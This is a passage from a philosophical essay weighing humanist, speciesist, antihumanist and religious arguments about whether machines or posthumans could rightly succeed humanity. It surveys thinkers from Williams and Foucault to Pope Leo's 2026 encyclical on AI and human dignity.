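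The ordinary idea of a human being also separates humans from nonhumans less firmly than humanists might want. If the silicon neighbours count as human because they grew up among us and share our lives, then an android raised by a family from infancy would have some claim to be called human, while an equally conscious data centre would have almost none. Making this idea the only ground for moral status would be unfair, because too much would depend on having a face and a childhood. Grau holds that being human is one morally relevant fact among others, leaves open how much it counts, and allows that a nonhuman could sometimes have equal or higher status.

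Savulescu and his critics also disagree about where reasons come from. Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if she could come to be motivated to do it by thinking soundly from the concerns she already has. Savulescu objected that, on this account, parents who did not care about their children would have no reason to care about them. Grau answers that such parents might come to care if they thought and imagined well enough. He adds that if reasons exist independently of anyone's motives, a reason to care about humanity could be one of them. This second point is more useful here because it allows the rest of the debate to continue without settling where reasons come from. Patrone (2013) also answers Savulescu in *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’*, and considers his attack on Williams the most thorough.

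### E.T. and the three grades of speciesism

Simon Cushing's *Against “Humanism”* (2003) attacks the view that all humans, and only humans, have the basic rights of persons. He distinguishes three ways of holding it and compares each with a form of racism.

The bluntest view in favour of preferring humans makes rights depend on species itself. Cushing's counterexample is E.T., the alien in Steven Spielberg's film, who is intelligent and feels pain but is not human. The overwhelming majority of the students he asked agreed that killing E.T. would be as wrong as killing an ordinary adult human, and so would be murder.

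A milder preference for humans uses species only as a guide to the abilities that matter, such as moral agency. This is no more objectionable in principle than ruling out men as surrogate mothers. But it does not protect every human, because babies and some severely disabled people are not moral agents.

The mildest version gives every moral agent rights automatically and lets agents extend rights to others, favouring their own species if they choose. Cushing objects by comparing this to a hypothetical committee that extends rights to white babies but leaves nonwhite orphans available for medical experiments, on the ground that none of the babies had a claim to rights to begin with. He concludes that we must either deny that many humans are persons or accept that many animals are.

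The E.T. example is a convincing argument against the view that only humans can have rights, and it would be just as convincing with a conscious robot in E.T.'s place. The committee example is a less fair test, because we are horrified partly by our belief that the orphans do have a claim, even though we are meant to assume they don't. Neither example counts against the kind of loyalty that Williams defends, since a resister can agree that killing E.T. would be murder and still refuse to give the Earth to E.T.'s species.

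Many people prefer not to appeal to species itself, and say instead that humans matter more because humans can reason, or because machines feel nothing. Jaquet (2024), in *Indirect Defenses of Speciesism Make No Sense*, calls this an indirect defence. The usual objection is that some humans lack the chosen feature and some nonhumans have it. Jaquet adds an objection that would hold even if all humans, and only humans, had the feature. He argues that a feature can justify only discrimination based on that feature, so he asks what actually causes people to discriminate, which may differ from the reason they give. A man who treats white people better and says it is because they are cleverer is responding to race, and is using intelligence to rationalise it.

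Some people say that machines do not count morally because they are not conscious. One way to test whether this is their real reason is to ask what they would do if there were good evidence that some machines were conscious. It is their reason if they would then treat those machines differently, but not if they would look for another excuse. However, the test only shows people's motives, and someone can do the right thing from a bad motive. If machines feel nothing, unplugging one does not harm it, even if the person who does it simply dislikes machines.

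### How people rank humans and animals

*Humans First* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) reports six studies with about 2,200 participants. Most participants gave humans priority over animals even when the animals were described as having equal or greater mental capacities. Mental capacity made some difference, but species alone had a large effect. These results fit Jaquet's suspicion that talk of reason and language is often a rationalisation. They fit Williams's account equally well, since he said that no further reason lay behind "it's a human being".

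The preference seems to be weaker in childhood. In *Children Prioritize Humans over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks and colleagues (2021) gave about 620 people, both adults and children aged five to nine, dilemmas in which they could save either humans or animals (dogs or pigs), but not both. Almost all the adults would save one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs. The children often chose several dogs over one human, and most chose ten pigs over one human. The researchers concluded that people probably learn from their society to rank humans so far above animals. This is evidence against the view that the full adult preference is an instinct. It does not show that the preference is wrong, because children also have to learn good habits such as keeping promises.

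Jaquet argues in *A Debunking Argument Against Speciesism* that the belief that human interests matter much more than those of animals comes largely from unease about eating meat. Most people who eat meat think it wrong to harm animals unnecessarily, and they feel better believing that animals count for little. If he is right, the belief deserves less trust. But his explanation does not extend to a preference for humans over machines, because unease about eating meat does not involve machines. A similar unease could develop among people who depended on the unpaid work of systems that they half suspected of having feelings.

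The most useful result for judging posthuman futures is that many participants in *Humans First* thought every individual should put its own species first. Some also thought that humans were worth more in an absolute sense. Someone who believes this would expect a fair-minded alien to put humans first too, while the others would expect the alien to put its own species first and would not blame it for doing so.

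### Values that hold for one species

Nicholas Agar, a philosopher from New Zealand, developed a view of the second kind, which he calls species-relativism, in *Humanity's End* (2010). On this view, some experiences and ways of living that members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another. Agar uses it to argue against radical enhancement, which would raise people's abilities far beyond anything humans have had. Someone who trains for months to run a marathon in under four hours has achieved something worthwhile. A being that could run as fast as a car would find the race pointless, and neither would be mistaken. So even if posthumans lived splendidly by their own standards, we could have good reason not to become like them.

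This view permits humans and their successors each to prefer a future for their own kind, without contradiction, just as two families can each put their own children first. It also explains why people who are neither stupid nor bigoted may be unmoved by a successionist's list of superior machine pleasures.

If only one species can have the planet, Agar's view gives each side a reason to want it but does not decide between them. Williams quotes the egoist Max Stirner, who said that a tiger attacking him was in the right, and that he was also in the right when he struck it down. If all values were relative, machines that removed us would be like Stirner's tiger, and we could fight them but not accuse them of wrongdoing. We could accuse them only if at least one principle held for both sides, such as a ban on killing persons. Agar says only that certain values are relative, so his view leaves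 room for such a principle but does not supply it.

The same principle limits what loyalty allows. A father may carry his own daughter out of a burning house before he goes back for a neighbour's, without believing that the neighbour's child is worth less. But he may not push the other girl into the flames to clear the stairs. Likewise, people who are loyal to humanity may refuse to build successors, spend their money on human children first and resist anyone who tries to remove them. Loyalty does not entitle them to torment or enslave a conscious machine. Justifying that would require showing that humans are worth more than the machine, in a way that the machine itself ought to accept, and neither Williams nor Agar tries to show it.

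Williams noticed that critical people tend to distrust group loyalty in the strong and to sympathise with it, up to a point, in the weak. He left the reason open, but one likely reason is that a weak group uses its loyalty mostly to protect itself, while a strong one can use it to excuse what it does to others. Humans would be the weak group if they faced a superintelligence. At present, though, they can copy, alter or delete any AI system they own. If one of those systems is conscious, human loyalty deserves the distrust usually directed at strong groups.

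## The antihumanist objections

People who argue about speciesism disagree over how much being human should count. Antihumanists raise a more basic doubt about whether we can rely on the idea of the human at all. Readers often confuse three antihumanist complaints because they all sound hostile to humanity. The theoretical complaint is that "man" is too recent or too ideological an idea to be a foundation for knowledge or ethics. The political complaint is that Europeans modelled the universal human on a few people and used the model against everyone else. The third is a low opinion of human beings themselves. A person can hold any of these views without the others, and only someone who holds the third comes close to recommending a world without people.

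### "Man" as a foundation

In November 1946, the French philosopher Jean Beaufret wrote to Martin Heidegger to ask what role was left for humanism. Heidegger answered in his *Letter on "Humanism"*, where he opposed humanism because it "does not set the humanitas of the human being high enough". Humanists had usually defined a human being as a rational animal, or as a unity of body, soul and spirit. Heidegger thought these definitions left out our relation to being, though he did not call them false. Roughly, a dog can see a tree, but a person can also be struck that the tree exists at all, and can ask what it means for anything to exist. Heidegger called the human being the shepherd of being, and denied that he was defending the inhuman.

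The *Letter* offers successionists little support. If skill in reasoning was never what set humans apart, a machine that reasons better has not surpassed us in the way that matters. But the *Letter* also supports humanists less than its references to dignity suggest. Heidegger says that this kind of thinking honours being and is not for the sake of human beings and their civilisation. If humans matter because they are shepherds of being, a better shepherd could replace them, whereas inherent dignity belongs to each person whatever they do.

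Heidegger joined the Nazi party in 1933. According to Andrew J. Mitchell, the *Letter* was his first publication after the war, when a French denazification committee had banned him from teaching. The Hungarian Marxist Georg Lukács, in *Heidegger Redivivus* (1951), read it as essentially a self-defence. Heidegger's motive does not refute his argument, but it is a reason to ask whom the higher standard would protect. He declined to derive rules of conduct from that standard.

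Althusser (1964), in *Marxism and Humanism*, objected to humanism as a way of explaining history. He thought it assumed that there is a universal human essence and that each individual carries it. On his reading, the young Marx relied on both assumptions. Marx first took freedom and reason to be the human essence, and expected the Prussian state to reform itself by becoming more rational. When the new king turned out to be a despot, Marx explained history instead as the loss and recovery of the human essence. From 1845 he gave up explanations based on a human essence and wrote about productive forces and the relations between classes.

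Althusser called the result theoretical antihumanism. He said we can know nothing about people until we have burned the philosophical "myth of man" to ashes. Norman Geras disputed this as a reading of Marx, but the method can be good even if the reading is wrong. For example, competition and the price of cotton explain why mill owners cut wages in a slump better than human greed does, since the same owners were just as greedy when they raised wages in the last boom.

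Althusser did not expect or want humanism to disappear from ordinary life. He considered it ideology, by which he meant the images and ideas through which people live their relation to their circumstances, and he thought that even a communist society would need some ideology. His immediate subject was the Soviet Union, which had adopted the slogan "All for Man" after Stalin's death. He accepted that this humanism expressed a real rejection of terror and repression, but thought it could not explain how the terror had come about or what legal and political institutions would prevent another.

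That objection is fair as a point about explanation, but it has little bearing on ethics. An epidemiologist can trace cholera to a water pump without any theory of the good life, but she needs some idea of what is good for people to see why anyone should close the pump. Althusser wrote that revolutionaries had always aimed to end exploitation and so to liberate people, and nothing in his theory of exploitation suggests ending it by eliminating the people who are exploited.

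Foucault's image of man being erased like a face drawn in sand has misled more readers than anything in Althusser. The argument behind it, in *The Order of Things*, is about how European scholars divided up their subjects. In the eighteenth century they studied general grammar, natural history and the theory of value, and "man" had no separate place among these. Around 1800, philology, biology and economics took over, and scholars began to treat man as a being who lives, works and speaks, and who is both the knower and the object of knowledge. Psychology and sociology developed between the new sciences. Foucault guessed that this arrangement might crumble as the earlier one had. Étienne Balibar connects the renewed interest in the passage with recent discussions of posthumanism in anthropology, though he thinks the supporting analyses now matter more than the prediction.

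Foucault's own example of such an ending is natural magic, which he says dropped out of Western knowledge from the seventeenth century, although people went on believing in it for a long time. This change did not require anyone to die, and the same would be true if "man" dropped out of knowledge.

The theoretical objection, that "man" is too much a product of modern Europe to guide us, damages a humanist who needs a fixed human essence, which biologists have their own reasons to doubt. It does less damage to a humanist who starts from hunger, fear and the need for company, which people had long before 1800. Even if the objection succeeded completely, it would only remove a reason against replacing us, not give a reason to do so. It would also apply to successionists, because "intelligence", "consciousness" and "worth" have histories too, and the idea of a worthy successor is even more recent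 than that of "man".

### The people left out

The Jamaican philosopher Sylvia Wynter agreed that Europeans had invented "Man", and asked whom the invention had harmed. In a 2003 essay, she argued that one group had presented its picture of itself as a picture of the whole species. In the Renaissance version, Man was a rational citizen, and Europeans cast the peoples of the Americas and enslaved Africans as his irrational opposites. In a later version, which borrowed from Darwin and from economics, Man was a successful breadwinner favoured by natural selection, and the colonised and the poor were cast as people it had not favoured.

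Rosi Braidotti makes a similar case in *The Posthuman* (2013) using Leonardo da Vinci's drawing of Vitruvian Man, the well-proportioned figure with outstretched arms inside a circle and a square. She takes him as the standard by which Europeans judged women, colonised peoples and disabled people defective. She also observes that not everyone can be sure that they have always counted as human.

Donna Haraway chose the cyborg as her alternative to this figure because it has no pure origin to defend. She hoped it might suit "a post-gender world", a phrase quoted in The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning*. She also knew that cyborgs came out of military research and big business. In her manifesto, she allowed that, depending on politics, a world of cyborgs could mean either a final grid of control over the planet or people no longer fearing their kinship with animals and machines.

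The history behind this objection is hard to dispute, but its implications are less obvious. People who have been excluded from the category of "human" may want to join it, redefine it or abolish it, but they would gain nothing from being eliminated along with those who excluded them. Wynter wanted to secure the well-being of the whole human species, not just of the one group that had been speaking for it, and forced replacement would exclude everyone.

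The political objection is a good argument against some successionists. Colonisers ranked peoples by rationality and said that the more rational were entitled to the land of the less rational. A successionist who says that more intelligent beings are entitled to our planet keeps the ranking and puts machines at the top. Critical posthumanists want to abolish the ranking, which is their main difference from successionists.

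In *Dehumanisation, or, Humanism Without Humans*, Stefan Herbrechter argues for "humans without humanism", people who have stopped regarding themselves as the centre of everything. He contrasts this with a humanism without humans, in which people keep improving themselves with technology until no people are left. He calls for resistance to an economic and technical system that would do away with biological life, even though some people find that prospect enticing.

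However, his position leaves him unable to object to successors merely because they are machines. He recommends some "strategic misanthropy" and hopes empathy might extend across species and perhaps even to some technical objects. He has a clear case against forced replacement, since it would crush vulnerable creatures, but much less to say against a voluntary handover to machines that looked after animals better than we do.

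The British philosopher Kate Soper challenges critical posthumanists on two points. She doubts that blurring the line between the organic and the inorganic would be especially pleasant or liberating for anyone. A pacemaker, for example, crosses that line and steadies a woman's heartbeat without giving her any new political freedom. Soper also points out that when posthumanists ask us to treat animals better, they are appealing to human beings, because only humans could respond.

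Herbrechter concedes this when he says that humans are the only creatures capable of moral responsibility. Braidotti also admits that critics of humanism often end up relying on humanist ideals, and names freedom as her own favourite. Soper's second point shows that these critics need human agents, but not that the agents must always be human, since a machine that could respond to the same appeal might take on the same responsibility.

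Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist from Martinique who joined the Algerian war of independence, attacked European humanism more fiercely than any of them. In *The Wretched of the Earth* (1961), he told his readers to leave a Europe whose people were "never done talking of Man, yet murder men everywhere they find them". But he thought that European thought had, at one time or another, contained all the elements of a solution to humanity's problems, and that Europeans had failed to act on them. He asked the colonised peoples to do better and to create a new humanity, for Europe's sake as well as their own.

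Fanon's accusation makes sense only if the murdered men were human and the killers should have known it. The French writer Robert Antelme, who survived the Nazi camps, wrote that an executioner can kill a man but cannot change him into something else. On this view, the people humanism's defenders excluded have a complaint because humanism was right about who matters and its defenders broke their word.

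Zakiyyah Iman Jackson, whom Herbrechter quotes, is less hopeful about including more people in humanity. She argues that what we call dehumanisation is often the violence of being brought into a humanity that already has a racial hierarchy, and being placed at the bottom. This is a serious warning against inclusion on somebody else's terms, but Fanon had already seen the danger and urged newly independent countries not to copy European states and institutions. Giving everyone an equal place would answer Jackson's complaint in a way that human extinction would not.

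### Humanist words in AI policy

The suspicion that humanist language can cover up somebody's interests now appears in criticism of AI policy. Blaszczyk (2025), in *Confronting Empty Humanism in AI Policy*, complains that governments and companies put human beings at the centre of their statements about AI and then do little for them. President Trump's January 2025 order on AI named "human flourishing" as a priority while loosening regulation. Andrew Ferguson, as chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, used the phrase 17 times in one conversation. American judges say that human authors are at the centre of copyright law, but publishers and other intermediaries usually collect the money.

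Lobbyists for opposite causes have used much the same vocabulary. OpenAI invoked freedom and democracy when it asked the American government for a generous reading of the rules on using copyrighted work, while the Motion Picture Association invoked "uniquely American human creativity" in asking for a stricter one. Europe's AI Act requires human oversight of some systems, but scholars warn that the overseers may rubber-stamp decisions they cannot evaluate.

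Althusser's theory of ideology helps explain how this happens without a conspiracy. He wrote that the rising middle class of the eighteenth century presented its own demands as the demands of humanity, partly to win over the workers it was going to exploit, but that it had to believe its own myth before it could convince others. An executive who talks about human flourishing may likewise sincerely identify it with his company's next product.

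Blaszczyk does not conclude that lawmakers should stop caring about people. He also allows that some of the rules must have had an effect, or lobbyists would not fight them. His complaint depends on a humanist standard, because calling an oversight rule empty assumes that somebody should actually be in control. The sensible response is to ask who gains power or money from each humanist promise, and who can sue when it is broken. By that test, a right to appeal against a machine's decision is worth more than references to flourishing.

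### Chomsky and Foucault on domination

In November 1971, at Eindhoven University of Technology, Chomsky and Foucault debated whether politics needs an idea of human nature. Horváth notes in *Chomsky-Foucault Debate on Power vs Justice (1971)* that Foucault edited the text before it was published, so it is not an exact record.

The American linguist Noam Chomsky thought that creative work, free from arbitrary control, was a fundamental human need. He argued that a decent society should therefore give it as much room as possible, and that anyone who wants to coerce others has to justify doing so, for instance by showing that survival requires it. He concluded that workers should run their own industries through councils and free associations.

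Foucault thought the more urgent task was to expose power where people did not expect it, in schools, hospitals and psychiatry as well as in governments. He feared that people would base any picture of human nature on the society they were trying to change. Socialists around 1900 hoped to free a human nature that capitalism had repressed. But they imagined people with middle-class tastes and middle-class families, and the Soviet Union, he said, went on to rebuild that model.

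Chomsky accepted that our idea of human nature is partial and shaped by our society, but replied that we have to act on partial knowledge anyway. When he broke the law to oppose the Vietnam War, he could not rule out that his protests would provoke something worse, but doing nothing was dangerous too. This is a good but limited answer. A doctor with an incomplete theory of nutrition should still feed a starving patient and be ready to change the diet.

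Foucault and Chomsky clashed most sharply over class war. Foucault said that workers fight the ruling class because they want to take power, and that "one makes war to win, not because it is just". Chomsky answered that he would not want the workers to win if he became convinced that their victory would lead to a police state based on terror. Foucault then said that their victory would abolish class power. Chomsky replied that this was a justification, and that people would have to think the result just. He tried to ground justice in fundamental human qualities, but admitted, "if you press me too hard I'll be in trouble".

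Forced replacement shows why Foucault needed more than the abolition of class power. Machines that killed everyone would end class rule, along with psychiatry and prisons. Foucault surely would not have called this a victory, but he could not have explained why without mentioning what happens to people. If conflicts are only about winning, humans who fought such machines could not accuse them of doing wrong.

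Foucault had another resource, though he made little use of it in Eindhoven. Earlier in 1971 he had helped found a group that collected and published French prisoners' accounts of their conditions. Readers don't need a theory of human nature to understand that a cell is freezing or that guards beat people. The American philosopher Richard Rorty later generalized this approach, advising defenders of human rights to stop asking what humans essentially are and instead tell sad stories that make listeners care about strangers.

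We can often object to domination without a theory of what people need, provided that its victims can complain. Guardianship is harder to judge this way because its subjects may be content. If they are, a critic has to say what they are missing, which is a claim about human needs, even if a modest one.

Chomsky's need for creative work is one candidate. His evidence was that he had never met a child who did not want to build something out of blocks, and he blamed schools and other oppressive institutions when adults lost the urge. This is weak evidence for a universal need, since plenty of free and well-rested adults prefer watching football to making things. Even if he was right, good guardians would provide opportunities for creative work, so his case against them would have to rest, like Marx's, on the demand that people control their work together.

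### Low opinions of humanity

The British philosopher John Gray holds humanity in contempt without doubting the concept of humanity. In *Straw Dogs* (2002), he describes humans as clever, greedy animals that cannot control their fate, and he regards belief in moral progress as the Christian hope of salvation with God removed. He calls the species "not obviously worth preserving" and expects the Earth to recover once humans are gone.

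Gray's pessimism does not support the case for machines succeeding humans. If technology has never made its inventors wiser, there is little reason to expect it to produce wise successors, and a person who thinks all talk of progress is a myth cannot consistently promote the next stage of evolution. Gray also does not ask anyone to bring about our extinction. His advice is closer to contemplation, as he wonders whether the aim of life might be simply to see.

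Radical ecologists judge humanity by what it has done to other species. The Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss, who founded the deep ecology movement, taught that all living things have in principle an equal right to flourish. Some later writers extend this equality to objects. One writer quoted in The New Atlantis holds that every nonhuman thing has an inner side that others can never fully grasp, so human extinction would remove only one kind of inwardness from the world. It is unclear how many of these writers want extinction and how many expect or want only the collapse of modern civilisation. Haraway has suggested that the human population might shrink rather than disappear, falling to two or three billion over the next couple of centuries.

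The damage humans have done to nature is a weak reason to conclude that they should die out. Humanity has no single will, and newborns have done none of the damage. Even if the species as a whole had behaved very badly, its members would keep their dignity, because they never had to earn it. An ecologist who rejects dignity can still ask whether people could live less harmfully, as many have done, before deciding that they should not live at all. The ecological case for extinction also supports leaving the planet to other species, such as whales and beetles. A machine civilisation would need mines, power stations and cooling for its computers, so an ecologist has good reason to dread it more than humanity.

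The English philosopher Nick Land welcomed the prospect of capitalism and technology displacing humanity, which the ecologists would dread. In essays he wrote at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, he described the history of capitalism as an artificial intelligence from the future assembling itself out of human materials. "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future," he wrote in 1994. He saw markets and machines as a single process that learns and grows, and human attempts to restrain it as a kind of immune reaction that would fail.

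Left-wing critics who compare capitalism to a misaligned superintelligence would recognise much of this picture, but they want people to take control of the process, while Land welcomes it. Althusser also explained history through structures instead of human choices, and he wanted exploitation to end. Seeing people as the carriers of an impersonal process evidently does not decide whose side to take. Land's preference comes mostly from admiration for intelligence that grows without limit. Even if he was right that such intelligence will win, that tells us little about whether to be glad, as the discussion of Sutton's argument from inevitability showed.

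### Kirsch on the revolt against humanity

Adam Kirsch argued in his 2023 book that the ecologists' hostility to humanity and the transhumanists' hopes for it are converging. In the part published in The American Scholar, he imagines humanity on a crumbling mountain ledge. Antihumanists expect us to fall and would not regret it, while transhumanists expect us to climb until we are no longer human. Both think that human nature as it is cannot get us to safety and that *Homo sapiens* will disappear. The Christian magazine Comment also finds that both groups believe humanity, as traditionally understood, has no future.

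Antihumanists and transhumanists do agree, but mostly on a prediction. Kirsch's example of a transhumanist is Toby Ord, who says he loves humanity for its capacity to flourish and wrote a book about how to prevent its destruction. Ord expects our descendants to become something beyond present humanity, but he hopes for this as gradual enhancement, not out of hostility to anyone. Each camp would also be appalled if the other succeeded. Hans Moravec, for example, imagined robots spreading through space and turning all matter, living or dead, into computers, which a deep ecologist would consider about the worst possible outcome.

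Charles Rubin, who reviewed the book in The New Atlantis, accepts the convergence and says he noticed it himself in 1994. But he rejects Kirsch's concession that humanists cannot set limits to the posthuman future without betraying their own principles of freedom, reason and moral autonomy. Rubin argues that the other side has no special claim to these principles, since any programme that ended humanity quickly would leave people very little freedom. He is right, and humanists often limit freedom, for example by forbidding people to sell themselves into slavery.

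Kirsch also admires his subjects' willingness to make sacrifices. He takes the idea from religious thinkers, for whom giving up some power can express a belief in something greater than oneself. He also finds it in ecologists who renounce children and in transhumanists who would give way to machines. Rubin thinks this description hardly fits transhumanists, who promise immortality and new sexual pleasures. It fits the ecologists better, but their sacrifice is odd. Parents who go without things for their children know who will benefit, whereas a generation that gives up having children benefits forests, which cannot be aware of the sacrifice.

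## The religious objections

Unlike antihumanists, most religious critics of posthuman futures think very highly of human beings. They object to machines or redesigned people taking humanity's place, but also to a secular humanism that makes humanity its own standard of value. They think human worth comes from God, and that people who forget this will eventually fail to defend human worth. A secular humanist may therefore agree with them that forced replacement is wrong but still have to answer their charge that she cannot explain why.

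### Whether dignity needs God

In Genesis, God creates human beings in his own image, and later gives this as the reason nobody may shed their blood. Believers disagree about what the image is. Noreen Herzfeld, a theologian and computer scientist, compared three readings in *In Our Image* (2002). The image might be an ability such as reason, the job of looking after the Earth on God's behalf, or, as the Swiss Protestant Karl Barth thought, a relationship with God and with other people.

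The first reading has the same problem as Kant's account of dignity, because some humans cannot reason and some machines might. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI from two of its offices, comes close to this reading by treating intelligence as an essential part of how God made humans in his image. The note avoids extending that image to machines by denying that they are intelligent in the same way, which works only if that denial is correct. Tornielli (2025), in *AI*, explained to readers of the Vatican's newspaper that AI performs tasks but cannot think.

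The American philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff relied on God's love instead of human abilities. His argument in *Justice: Rights and Wrongs* (2008) runs roughly as follows:

1. All human beings have certain rights simply because they are human, including people with advanced dementia and infants who will never reason.
2. These rights depend on a great worth that all of them share.
3. No ability can explain this worth, because some humans lack whichever ability we choose.
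4. If God loves every human being equally and permanently, that love gives each of them great worth.
5. So God's love would explain human rights, and secular thinkers have found nothing else that does.

Love can confer worth in this way. A commoner gains standing when a queen befriends him, even if he has done nothing to earn it. And God's love, unlike a family's, would never leave out an abandoned child. But this view faces a dilemma that goes back to Plato. If God loves people because they already have worth, an atheist can appeal to that worth too. If they have worth only because he loves them, he might have loved something else instead. Wolterstorff takes the second view, and believers may not mind, since parents do not choose their children on merit either. However, a love that ignores abilities could also ignore whether its object is made of flesh or silicon, so nothing in the argument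 prevents God from loving a machine.

The French Jesuit Henri de Lubac wrote *The Drama of Atheist Humanism* (1944) during the German occupation of France. He argued that early Christians had welcomed the news that they bore God's image because it freed them from fate and the rule of the stars. Nineteenth-century thinkers such as Ludwig Feuerbach, however, came to see God as a rival who had robbed people of their greatness. De Lubac answered that people who cannot appeal to anything above society cannot resist its demands. He concluded that people can organise the world without God, but that in the end they will organise it against human beings.

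Hitler and Stalin gave de Lubac plenty of evidence for his argument. But Christian kings burned heretics, and largely secular countries such as Denmark protect their citizens about as well as any country ever has. De Lubac's followers could reply that Denmark still benefits from its Christian inheritance, but this is hard to test because nobody knows how long such an inheritance should last. His argument is a stronger objection to humanists who value humanity for its greatness. If people are the measure of all things because they are the most intelligent beings, they will lose that position when something more intelligent arrives. Humanists who start from inherent dignity avoid this problem because they don't base human worth on intelligence.

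Edward Harcourt gives a secular reply in *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, a June 2026 post on Oxford's AI ethics blog. He fears that people will think they have to choose between Catholic doctrine and the view that humans are machines, which would leave us little to say if AI turned out to be the more powerful machine. He finds a third possibility in Cora Diamond's remarks on names and funerals. He argues that we treat one another as special before we have any theory about it. Dementia in a human being is a tragedy, not a technical failure, and a dead body is a powerful presence, while a robot that has stopped working is rubbish. On this view, Christians and secular philosophers offer competing accounts of something both already recognise.

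Harcourt shows that people can believe in human dignity without theology, but he does less to show that the belief is true. He calls our specialness to one another "hard-wired", yet slaveholders had the same wiring and still sold people, so we sometimes need a reason to correct our responses. Believers can say that God loves the slave whatever the slaveholder feels, and a Kantian can say that the slave has purposes of her own. Neither can prove their starting point to a determined sceptic, and both can be surer that slavery is wrong than of any theory that explains why.

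### *Quo vadis, humanitas?*

The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, published in March 2026, is the more detailed of two Catholic documents that year on posthuman futures. The commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican, approved the text unanimously. It starts from the observation that humans are finite and know it. People can try to escape this condition or pretend that nothing lies beyond it, but the commission wants them to live with the tension and hope for a fulfilment that only God can give.

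The theologians see transhumanism as presumption. They find the confidence behind its hope of achieving immortality through technology "both naive and arrogant". They see posthumanism as escapism, because it starts from a low opinion of the human and dissolves the border between people and machines. Here they have critical posthumanists such as Braidotti in mind, but they later attribute to posthumanism the dream of an evolutionary leap beyond humanity, which belongs to successionists and some transhumanists. Braidotti's complaint that Europeans treated some people as less than human is hardly escapist, and it has much in common with the commission's own concern for the victims of history.

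The commission opposes both movements by describing a person's identity as a gift and a task. Nobody makes themselves from nothing. People receive their bodies, first language and parents' care before they can choose anything, and they learn to act freely because others have looked after them. They then have to make something of what they have received. The commission compares this to sewing a suit that fits instead of putting on a ready-made uniform. It says that the gift comes from God, whereas Sandel left room for secular readers.

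It makes four main complaints about the two movements:

- They judge the human condition harshly, and the body above all, so their wish for progress may come from resentment.
- They value people for becoming more perfect, which raises the question of whether those who stay as they are have become "superfluous". The commission cites Jonas's imperative as the principle at risk.
- They could divide humanity into an enhanced class and a primitive one, without saying who would decide or what would become of families, schools and hospitals.
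- They dismiss religion as resignation, and treat reverence for life as an obstacle to research.

The third complaint is the most serious for a secular reader, and the evidence for it is mixed. Bostrom's "Transhumanist Values", which the commission cites in defining transhumanism, calls for everyone to have the opportunity to become posthuman. That answers the charge that transhumanists want an elite, but enhancement could still produce one, as Fukuyama fears. The first complaint is about motives, which don't determine whether research is useful, since a researcher who hates growing old may still discover a good treatment for arthritis.

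### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Pope Leo signed his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026 and published it ten days later. He did not present it as an attack on technology. At the launch, Cardinal Czerny (2026), in *Address by His Eminence Cardinal Michael Czerny*, called AI one of the great accomplishments of human ingenuity. Leo criticizes transhumanism and posthumanism in paragraphs 112 to 130, as part of a discussion of what it means to stay human. The National Catholic Register's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’: Pope Leo Makes His Case for Authentic Humanism* suggests that these movements caught his attention the way atheist governments caught the attention of earlier generations.

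Leo writes that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed". He must mean that no superior ability would entitle a machine to humanity's place, not that no machine may do anything better than we do. In paragraph 99, which Santa Clara University's *Do You Think You Understand AI Consciousness* quotes, he grants that AI often surpasses human intelligence in speed and computational capacity. Kant similarly distinguished skill, which has a price, from the dignity of persons.

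Leo also defends finitude. The theologian Anna Rowlands (2026), who spoke at the launch, said that people learn compassion, generosity and healthy dependence on one another partly through their limits. She added that Leo regards total autonomy and overcoming human limits as false promises of salvation that create new dependencies and inequalities.

Leo does think people should become more than they are, but he expects this to come from grace, the free help by which God gives people a share in his own life. Catholics call the result divinisation. The commission borrows Dante's word *transumanar*, to pass beyond the human, and distinguishes two ways of doing so. One is for people to open themselves to something greater than human nature. A saint who surpasses herself in this way is still the same woman, with the same body and the same friends. The other way, which successionists recommend,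 is to replace or suppress human nature.

People who don't believe in grace have no reason to wait for it, but much of the encyclical doesn't depend on grace. The National Catholic Register observes that Leo begins with a natural humanism, whereas John Paul II began with God becoming human, and that Leo speaks of dignity, justice and fraternity in terms non-Christians can share. Leo also wants to keep technological power from concentrating in a few hands, and Harcourt shares that aim without accepting his theology.

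### Limits and the relief of suffering

Neither document uses the idea that limits teach compassion to argue against curing conditions such as blindness. The commission welcomes prevention campaigns, early diagnosis and better treatments, and says that we must not resign ourselves to every limitation and fragility. It also says that its complaint about resentment does not apply to the struggle against unjust conditions.

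It is less clear about where enhancement should stop. The theologians ask how far people may enhance themselves while keeping the good of the human being as the final goal, and answer that people must balance what is technically possible with what is "humanly sensible". That answer will not help a doctor decide whether to prescribe a drug that doubles the normal lifespan. The theologians also list advanced prostheses and drugs that improve concentration as enhancement technologies, so they have the same trouble as Fukuyama and Sandel in separating enhancement from treatment.

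Disability shows how hard the line is to draw. The commission holds that God does not directly will congenital disabilities, but that a disability can be an occasion for good, wisdom and beauty, and is an inescapable part of the disabled person's identity. Many deaf people would agree about their deafness. A man with a painful wasting disease might say that he has learned patience from it but would still get rid of it tomorrow if he could. The passage gives a strong reason to respect all of these people as they are, and to reject the idea that any of them should not have been born, but no reason to refuse the man a cure.

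A further difficulty with using finitude against enhancement is that enhanced people would still be finite. Someone who lived for five hundred years would still have been born to particular parents, would still need other people, and would still die. The commission insists that no technique can make a finite being infinite. If that is true, only someone who claims that enhancement can abolish finitude is guilty of presumption. So a believer who accepts the whole argument can still take the drug, provided that she does not expect it to save her or look down on those who go without. The argument does clearly rule out treating people as obsolete because they have limits.

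### If paragraph 99 is false

Leo's most disputed claim is in paragraph 99, where he writes that artificial intelligences "do not undergo experiences", feel neither joy nor pain, and have no moral conscience. He is more cautious in paragraph 98, warning that any statement about AI may quickly become outdated and that scientists do not yet understand what happens inside these systems. The philosopher Robert Long points out the contrast in Experience Machines' *Magnifica Humanitas and the AI Ensoulment Hypothesis*. Long also quotes Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, who told the audience at the launch that his team keeps finding internal states that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief. Olah said he did not know what this meant. His findings don't refute Leo, because a state can function in some ways like fear without anyone feeling afraid, but they are a reason not to treat the question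 as settled.

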